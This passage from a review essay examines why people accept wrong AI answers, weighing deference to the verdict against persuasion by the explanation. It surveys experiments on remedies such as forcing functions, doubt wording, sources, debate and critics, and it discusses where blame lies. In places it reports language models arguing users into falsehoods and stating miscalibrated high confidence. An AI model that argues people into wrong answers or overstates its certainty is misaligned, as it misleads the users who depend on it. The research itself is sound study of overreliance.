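However, Lane and colleagues also suggest that evaluators use a narrative's coherence as a shortcut, which is closer to automation bias than to persuasion. So evidence that a text changed people's decisions does not show that the reasons in the text changed them.

The word "persuasion" can also imply intention. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines it as an intentional effort to influence someone. Anyone who uses the term for the reader's response alone should make clear that they mean the broad sense.

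### Adopting a new category

Cognitive surrender is one proposed category, and Lane and colleagues suggest another, "selective cognitive substitution". "Selective" suits their finding that evaluators followed the AI especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. New terms have some appeal because neither "automation bias" nor "persuasion" was meant for a machine that gives a verdict, argues for it and answers objections.

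But a new name for the whole 50-point rise would not help the system's makers decide whether to change the verdict, the text or the label. The new category would add something only if it predicted behavior that cue deference and persuasion together do not. It might predict, for instance, that people keep following an AI after seeing both that its record is poor and that its argument is bad, which neither trust nor reasons could explain.

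The neutral term "overreliance" avoids this problem because it describes the behavior without assuming a cause. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as an action rather than a feeling or attitude. They list automation bias as one possible explanation, along with complacency and system design, such as an interface that makes accepting an answer effortless. The term is useful at the start of an investigation, but the cause still has to be established.

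### Treating it as a mixture

Deference and persuasion may both lead people to accept an AI's answer, in proportions that vary with the task and the reader. The best evidence for this comes from the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, which varied the AI's track record and the form of its advice separately.

Among students who learned the right answers, a helpful record raised acceptance of a wrong answer by 46 percentage points in conversations and by 19 when the AI gave only a hint. But percentages near zero have little room to fall, so the researchers compared odds, the number of people who accept for each one who refuses. A helpful record multiplied the odds by about five for hints and nearly eight for conversations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .566). Jones and colleagues interpret this to mean that the AI's record and the conversation have separate effects that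 add together. Their secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, gives some reason to doubt this, because the record's effect on it was about twice as large in conversations as with hints (37 points against 18, p = .049).

The proportions also seem to vary between readers. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their first answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. Among people who were 90% confident, the language model succeeded about 17 points more often when it argued for the truth. This suggests that confident people judged what the model told them, at least in part, while unsure people had little knowledge to judge it with. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but self-rated expertise in the subject made no reliable difference.

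The effect of explanations also varies by task. Written explanations added to the harm from wrong diagnoses in the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, but explanations added almost nothing in the visual puzzles.

The weakness of this position is that some mixture will fit almost any result. To test it, researchers have to predict which part will grow and when. They could predict, for example, that the effect of content will be larger among readers who know what an irregular border looks like, and that the effect of the AI's name will shrink after people see it make mistakes. The position is also hard to use in an accident report that allows only one cause.

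Even so, it describes the evidence better than the alternatives, since experiments have repeatedly found effects of both the verdict and the text. The older terms are still useful for describing each part. "Automation bias" fits cases in which someone demonstrably failed to look at available evidence, and "persuasion" fits changes that depend on the text's content.

### Common mistakes

Text that looks persuasive does not by itself show that anyone was persuaded. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* used text analysis to confirm that its explanations differed on measures of persuasive language, yet the neutral version produced the clearest rise in reliance. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, appeals to authority, a classic persuasive technique, were associated with failure, but this association disappeared when the researchers accounted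 for the other techniques.

A model's score on a persuasion test is not much better as evidence. Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen models with nine automated tests, most of which measured persuasion of another language model rather than a person. The rankings from the eight reliable tests correlated at only 0.25 on average. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it often refused the task. Such a score partly measures whether a model will attempt persuasion, and is weak evidence of why a particular reader believed a particular answer.

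Acceptance alone is also not enough to infer automation bias. In the invented case, 20 people in every 100 would have called the mole melanoma without any AI. Others may have checked everything they could and found the reasons convincing. Acceptance is stronger evidence of automation bias when a simple check would have exposed the error. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Anyone who searched for those cases would have failed to find them, so the lawyers probably did not check properly.

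People also misread a group average as a fact about one person. In the invented case, 70 of every 100 people accepted the full output. Of those 70, 20 would have given the same answer without the AI, 25 more would have accepted its bare answer, 10 needed a reason of any kind and 15 needed the plausible one. Content therefore accounts for 15 of the 50 acceptances the AI added, or three tenths of the rise. That share describes the group and does not mean that each reader was three-tenths persuaded. For a randomly chosen person among the 70, the chance that content made the difference is 15 in 70, or about 21%.

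Even that figure holds only if the text never puts anyone off. A 15-point rise could also mean that the paragraph won over 20 people in every 100 and put off 5. To classify one person's acceptance, an investigator needs evidence about that person, such as an answer they gave before the explanation appeared or a record of what else they opened. If they answered "melanoma" before they saw the paragraph, it cannot have first convinced them.

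## Choosing remedies that make people check for themselves

Some remedies for overreliance try to change what people do with an AI's answer, and others change the text that comes with it. Whether a remedy works should depend on why people accept wrong answers. The table gives separate predictions for eight remedies for people who defer to the verdict and people who are convinced by the explanation's content.

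| Remedy | If people defer to the verdict | If the content convinces them |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the answer | Helps if they can judge the case | Helps only if they find evidence against the explanation |
| A delay before the answer appears | Helps if they examine the case while they wait | Little effect |
| Rewards for accuracy | Help, because checking becomes worth the effort | Help only if better evidence is within reach |
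| Training about AI errors | Helps, because it weakens trust in the verdict | Helps only if it covers the flaw in the argument |
| Hiding the explanation | No effect | Helps with wrong answers, but removes good reasons too |
| Neutral wording | Little effect | Little effect, because the reasons stay the same |
| Links to sources | Help if people open them | Help if the sources contradict the explanation |
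| Opposing arguments | Little effect, because people skip them | Help if people can weigh the two sides |

Neutral wording should mainly help people who take a confident or fluent style as a sign that the answer is right. Hiding the explanation should help them too.

A remedy's results can also help show why people accepted wrong answers. If paying people for accuracy makes them reject many more wrong answers, they probably weren't examining the answers closely before. But failure is weaker evidence than success, because a remedy can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a reward too small to care about.

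### More thought or more evidence

Suppose the makers of the mole system require users to wait a minute before accepting a diagnosis. A user who would have accepted the word "melanoma" at a glance now looks at their arm and remembers that the mole has been the same for years. The wait helps because this user had not been thinking about the diagnosis and had evidence of their own to check it against.

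Another user has already read the AI's paragraph, looked at the mole and seen the ragged edge. If they have to wait an extra minute, they look at the same edge again, and the paragraph still seems right. They need evidence from somewhere else, such as an old photograph or a doctor's opinion, which a delay does not provide.

More thought could even make this user more certain. In the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues, students who had more reason to think about convincing arguments agreed with them more, so closer attention may also make a false argument that looks sound more persuasive.

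Expertise may also protect people less when an AI argues for its answer than when it gives only a label. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and gave only a label, the tutors made fewer errors than the lay participants. When it gave written reasoning, the two groups did not differ reliably. However, the tutors again did better when the reasoning came with highlighted passages, and the difference between labels and arguments does not explain that result.

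People with little knowledge of a subject may not notice they need to check. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The misled students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so advising them to check whenever they felt unsure would have left many of the errors unchecked.

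### Deciding first and waiting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a decision to make the person think about it. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before anyone applied the idea to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. The first made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them revise their decision. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

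Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the pictures, the AI missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants could spot the omission by comparing the list with the picture.

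When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed the suggestion on which ingredient to remove 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. With a forcing function, they followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same pictures, so the forcing function recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

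The benefit was less clear for the full decision, which included the replacement. Forcing raised the share of correct decisions from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, could be due to chance. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Average accuracy in choosing the ingredient to remove was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which implies a drop of roughly five points on the pictures the AI had read correctly.

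These results fit the prediction for deference, because the evidence was in the picture and people used more of it when something made them stop and look. The results also fit persuasion, but only where the argument has a flaw that people can see for themselves. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, laypeople had only a photograph and some newly learned warning signs, and judging first made no detectable difference to their final accuracy.

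User satisfaction is a poor basis for choosing between such designs. The more participants trusted the AI and liked using it, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. On the full decision, cognitive forcing helped people who enjoyed effortful thinking more than people who didn't, though it helped both groups about equally in choosing which ingredient to remove.

When people review a language model's work, what they are asked to think about may matter more than whether they pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of them with planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered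 both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

People accepted flawed work least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the "what if" questions (p = .008), although they found the "what if" questions more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But no set of questions differed reliably from having none, so the experiment does not establish that any of them helped. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy before adjusting for differences between participants, but the lowest afterward. The results do not clearly fit either prediction. GPT-4o also wrote the questions about assumptions, so people may have checked the plan only against doubts that the same model could generate.

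Records of mouse and keyboard activity suggest that reading the task carefully first is a good habit. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), users who accepted few wrong answers tended to read the task carefully at the beginning and work more independently once they had verified the model's response. Those who accepted many kept returning to the response. But people who know more about a task may both read it more carefully and catch more errors, so careful reading may not be why they accepted fewer wrong answers.

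### Rewards for accuracy

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave wrong answers.

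In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

In later experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". The table shows the last two experiments, where each question came with a reminder of these terms. In one, participants saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. In the other, it appeared automatically.

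| Condition | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no reward | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, reward | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice displayed, no reward | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice displayed, reward | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

On these terms, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one half. Among rewarded participants in the request version, those with AI answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, which works out to a loss of about six cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent. Access to wrong advice therefore cost participants money even though the reward gave them a reason to be careful.

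The rewards had some effect. In the request version, participants asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions when they could win or lose money and 5.27 when they could not. In both versions, participants with AI were right more often when money was at stake. These results fit the prediction for deference, as does Shaw and Nave's finding that people who received rewards and feedback rejected more wrong answers.

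The large effect that remained does not mean that arguments had convinced everyone else. The researchers had told the model to answer briefly, so participants saw little argument. Many of them may have had only a faint memory to check the answer against. They could have searched the web, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model gets wrong. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly could reasonably expect it to get these right too. The participants do seem to have believed the answers rather than just typing them in to fill a gap. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with no money at stake averaged 75.9 out of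 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues do not settle why people said "I don't know" less often when shown the AI's wrong answers. People may have trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer when one was available, or taken fluency as a sign that they knew enough. Only the first is clearly deference to the AI. A test could present the same wrong answers as guesses from an anonymous stranger. If "I don't know" answers fell just as far, the availability of an answer would matter more than its source.

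Accountability can also work as an incentive. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which Skitka and colleagues told participants in advance what they would have to account for. People accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not have this benefit. So a clinic that judges its staff mainly on how many patients they see should not expect that accountability to make them check the AI.

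### Training people about AI errors

Training did not prevent errors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

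These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average across all the cases, including three without planted errors. If scores on those three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

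The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also does not separate deference from persuasion, so the result fits both predictions.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use, or to an untrained control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

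A general warning may therefore lower trust in an AI system without helping people find its mistakes. That fits the prediction for persuasion better than the one for deference, since students learned nothing from the text about the particular puzzles. But a short text may also be too little to change a habit of deferring. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do before they used a chatbot on diagnostic exercises. They still did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one.

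Training reduced errors in Skitka's flight simulator, but those students knew which gauges to check. Someone with a mole may learn that chatbots make mistakes and still not know how to spot them. More useful training would teach them that harmless moles can have ragged edges and that they should compare the mole with old photographs.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two ways to build checking into the AI system. One is a reflection machine, which asks the user questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it, what else could explain the facts and what the system might have overlooked. The reflection machine offers no diagnosis of its own.

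The other tool uses defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a conclusion. In a design by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, the system displays defeaters alongside its recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or on how the system handled them. For the mole, it could be a notice that the photograph is too blurred to show the border clearly. A rebutting defeater supports a different conclusion, as the eight-year-old photograph would by showing that the mole hasn't changed. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they put the contrary evidence in front of the user.

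A reflection machine should mainly help people who defer to the AI. If it asks why the mole might be melanoma, a user convinced by the AI's paragraph can simply reply that the border is ragged. A more specific question, such as whether the mole has changed, could also help this user because it leads to new evidence. Rebutting defeaters should help both kinds of user, provided they look at them. An undercutting defeater about the photograph would help less if the user has seen the ragged border on their own arm.

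One objection is that the user may defer to the reflection machine instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions and does not state facts. This reply is only partly convincing, since a question like "Have you noticed the ragged border?" can steer a person just as a statement can. Defeaters have a similar problem if the system that made the mistake also selects them, because it may overlook the same evidence again.

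The tools also take time, so they don't suit decisions that people must make in seconds. Users may learn to click through the questions, and too many defeaters could overwhelm users or become a formality. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varying the follow-up questions and adapting them to the substance of each reply, but accept that the right amount of interruption will differ between settings.

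Their case for both tools rests mainly on how the tools should work, and there is little experimental evidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which questions that made people reason about an AI's answers helped them recognise flawed claims. But Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about assumptions, much like those of a reflection machine, and found that they did not reliably reduce overreliance compared with no questions. Neither finding shows whether defeaters work. A good test would give some users a rebutting defeater and others an equally long pause, to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the interruption.

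### Making checks easier

Putting effort into checking an AI's recommendations seems to protect people from wrong ones better than explanations do. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Greater effort to verify recommendations made people less complacent about wrong ones. This comparison draws on studies with different tasks and systems, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment testing both remedies would be.

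Romeo and Conti cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people are more likely to trust automation unduly when its work is harder to verify. Telling people to put more effort into checking may therefore achieve little if checking remains difficult. Explanations that made checking easier did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

The finding about effort applies most directly to deference, because people who begin to check can find errors they would have missed. It applies to persuasion only when the check uses evidence from outside the AI's own argument. An app for examining moles could ask users to confirm that they have read the explanation carefully, which takes effort but adds no evidence. Pressing a button to see earlier photographs of the same skin would take less effort, and the photographs could correct both the user who read only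 the word "melanoma" and the one who went on to find the ragged border.

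## Choosing remedies that change or answer the argument

The makers of the mole system could also change what users read by deleting the explanation, rewording it, adding sources to it or showing reasons against it. If it matters why users accept the system's answer, most of these changes should mainly help people whom the explanation convinced.

### Withholding the explanation

Deleting the explanation is the easiest change. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, it would have prevented some errors by laypeople but also deprived them of help with correct diagnoses.

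Experts may lose this help without gaining any protection. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a ranked list of five possibilities with a comment on each.

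The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in, so the AI's accuracy also differed between formats. The table gives ranges where they reported separate figures for sound and faulty explanations.

| Format | AI right | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list (first entry) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |

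Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find GPT-4's errors. But radiologists followed incorrect diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little explanation. The advantage seems to have come from correct diagnoses, which GPT-4 gave more often when it reasoned step by step.

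An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning (p = .016), but the reasoning made no significant difference when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The trial is also weak evidence about errors, because GPT-4 made only four or five in each of these two formats. The shortest format averaged 63 words, so no group saw a bare cue.

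### Changing the wording

Neutral wording has little support as a remedy. When the US Army researchers compared persuasive styles, neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance.

Wording that expresses doubt has a larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's".

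The effect was much smaller when people read a full answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, personal in one group and impersonal in the other.

| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct |
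|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without doubts | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Only the personal wording made a reliable difference. Since the AI was right half the time, we can estimate from the two columns how often people agreed with its right and wrong answers. With the personal wording, agreement with wrong answers fell from roughly 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed above 90%.

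The researchers placed the doubts at random, so the doubts did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people look elsewhere. In the group with the personal wording, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the answers with doubts and 23.0% of the others. Wording can therefore prompt people to check, which should help both those who defer to the verdict and those whom the text convinces. But the doubts also made participants less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without doubts).

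More detailed displays of uncertainty have done less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the other three saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighting on uncertain words. No display improved accuracy. Highlighting words raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6%, but also with wrong ones, from 51.7% to 57.3%.

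Scores for each step made people check the answers less. Participants opened links for 31.8% of answers with scores, compared with 55.7% of answers without them, and searched the web less often. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information.

Expressions of doubt are most useful on wrong answers, but models are poor at putting them there. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Readers may also discount the doubts. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but Japanese participants were still 1.5 times as susceptible to overreliance.

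### Showing sources

Sources let a reader compare the AI's argument with something the AI did not write. In the 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, providing sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, although most participants never opened any.

Readers can't use a source to catch an error if they don't read it. In a pilot study for *Is That Clear?*, 21 people each saw one answer with a factual error that contradicted its supporting source, and only one person identified the error. In the main experiment, participants opened sources for fewer than half of the answers.

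People read far more evidence when it is next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false, stated how certain it was, and was wrong on half of the claims. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

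| Explanation | Opened all the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People who received an explanation opened less of the evidence, but they were not reliably more likely to use wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected them. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without it. Participants also declined more than a quarter of the right verdicts, perhaps because "do more research" was an easy choice with no penalty.

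Evidence can also act as a cue. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

Sources also expose only some kinds of error. The main experiment in *Is That Clear?* included a recommendation for a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it installed within one week. The delivery time matched the source, so participants could find the mistake only by comparing the answer with the original request.

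### Giving the case for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues had 80 participants check factual claims. Two-sided explanations, which covered both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, reduced overreliance compared with one-sided explanations, but they did not help people significantly more than a search engine did. In the later experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, though the groups were small.

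Researchers have since tested debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, lowered accuracy by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. People chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a single adviser, which they could question, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

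The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because people in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Answering at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The single adviser was also unusually bad. Someone who always believed it would be right about half the time, compared with 80% of the time if they always believed an AI with that accuracy on moles.

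A debate could harm that second person because it gives the wrong answer as much space as the right one, however weak the evidence for it. This false balance could make people doubt a correct diagnosis.

Listing alternatives is different from arguing for them. In the radiology trial, GPT-4's ranked list put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in three of these the right diagnosis appeared lower down. Radiologists still followed the wrong first entry most of the time. GPT-4's comments supported its ranking, for example by explaining why an alternative was less likely, so the list was closer to a one-sided argument than a debate. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other possibilities. But GPT-4 made different errors in each format, and those in the list may have been harder to notice.

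### Adding an independent critic

A critic is a second AI system that examines the first system's answer and points out problems. Unlike a debater, which has to argue for its assigned side, a critic can report that it found nothing wrong, which avoids false balance. A critic could supply Jovchevski and colleagues' defeaters. For the mole, it might point out that many harmless moles have ragged borders.

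The debate experiments test part of this idea with human readers. They show how people respond to opposing arguments, but not to a critic that decides whether to object. The debaters that Carro and colleagues used were also copies of one model, so they could share mistaken beliefs.

In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed the question with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each of which argued for one answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, so the discussion brought no clear benefit beyond the debate.

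The evidence for using a different model as the critic comes from experiments with AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave groups of seven AI judges conflicting beliefs and had them discuss a debate. In groups of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority changed their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In groups of different models, they did so 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% of the time when wrong. Discussion among different models therefore corrected more errors, but no one has yet shown that human readers would benefit in the same way.

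Letting an AI judge the arguments for the reader is also risky. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .068). As with a reflection machine, the reader may also defer to that AI instead.

### Teaching people how persuasion works

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. For about 15 minutes, participants predicted the next words of a text, imitated example answers and chose between replies as a reward model would. The examples included stereotypes, manipulation and emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

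Each of the 274 participants then talked to one AI agent. The agent asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without a specific cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain options as "Featured". Participants knew the payments were not real. The odds of doing what the agent wanted were 42% lower after the role-play, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower.

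The training seems to have made people resist honest persuasion too, since they also agreed to donate to the charity less often. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but see some sign of better judgment in the hotel scenario, where trained participants rated the agent as more truthful than the control group did. However, a higher rating for one honest agent does not show that people could tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

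General distrust does not explain the effect, because trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Scores on an AI literacy questionnaire do not explain it either, so it is unclear what participants learned that made them harder to persuade.

The study also cannot show whether the training reduces overreliance, because none of the three requests had a right or wrong answer. People who have learned to recognise emotional appeals may still believe a calm, false paragraph about a ragged border. For factual questions, teaching people to check answers outside the chat, as Randazzo and colleagues advise, may be more useful.

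### Testing a remedy before adopting it

A designer should measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, both with the remedy and with the answer alone. Without the answer-only group, a remedy could look successful only because the original explanation was harmful, in which case deleting the explanation might work just as well.

*Is That Clear?* shows why tracking only satisfaction or overall acceptance can mislead. In the study, 180 participants used a chatbot for everyday decisions, and it asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering. Those participants were more satisfied with the chatbot than the rest. They accepted more of the correct answers unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the answers that broke one of their stated requirements (52% against 39%).

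The AI should also be as accurate in the test as it is in use, because the break-even reasoning from the dermatology experiment applies here too. When there are two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p, a remedy that lowers acceptance of right answers by r points and of wrong answers by w points improves users' accuracy only if (1 − p)w is greater than pr. This means w only has to be larger than r when the AI is right half the time, but more than nine times as large when it is right 90% of the time.

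The experiments on expressions of doubt, uncertainty displays and evidence documents all used an AI that was right half the time. In such tests, a remedy that makes people more suspicious of every answer can look harmless or even helpful, but it could lower accuracy when the AI is usually right.

To show that the cause of acceptance should determine the remedy, researchers would need a more demanding experiment. They could show some people only a wrong diagnosis and others the same diagnosis with a plausible paragraph arguing for it from ragged borders. Half of each group would wait 30 seconds before answering, and the other half would read a reply to that argument. If the cause matters, waiting should work better for people who saw only the diagnosis, and the reply should work better for those who saw the paragraph. If one remedy works better in both groups, designers could choose it without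 asking why people accept wrong answers.

Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each of its four conditions to measure the difference between the two effects to within ten percentage points, assuming acceptance near 50% and one judgment per person.

None of the experiments on remedies by Buçinca, Ghosh, Kim, Warren, Carro, Fan and their colleagues has this design. Villavicencio and colleagues divide remedies into those that provide information, those that make people think and those that build skills, but their own experiment compares only ways of providing information. It is reasonable to predict that matching the remedy to the cause will help, but this still needs a direct test.

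## Deciding who is responsible for an accepted error

When someone accepts a wrong AI answer and harm follows, the blame may lie with the user, the developer that built the system, or the deployer (the organisation that put it to use). Calling the error automation bias suggests that the user failed to check the answer or that the deployer set up the checking badly, while calling it persuasion suggests that the developer is to blame for the text.

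### Why the label does not settle the blame

A developer can be at fault even if nobody read the explanation. It may have overstated the system's accuracy in its advertising, or put an "accept" button beside the verdict and the evidence three screens away. Telling people that advice comes from a computer may be enough to make them defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues (1998) in which 84 students considered the same reasoning more objective and rational when it was attributed to an expert system than when it was attributed to a human adviser.

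A reader can also be at fault for being convinced. A judge who accepts a lawyer's summary of an earlier case without reading the case has been persuaded, but has also failed to do part of the job.

Blame depends on what each party knew and could reasonably have done, as well as on what caused the error, so measuring the causes doesn't divide the blame either. In the invented experiment with five groups, the text accounted for half of the rise in wrong answers, but that doesn't make the developer half responsible. The table shows what could put each party at fault.

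| Party | If people defer to the verdict | If the text convinces them |
|---|---|---|
| User | Skipped a check that their role required | Took a claim on trust that they should have checked |
| Deployer | Left no time for checking, or penalised disagreement | Gave staff nothing to check except the AI's own text |
| Developer | Overstated the system's accuracy, or made checking difficult | Trained the system to win agreement, or knew it argued well for wrong answers |

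### Failing to check as negligence

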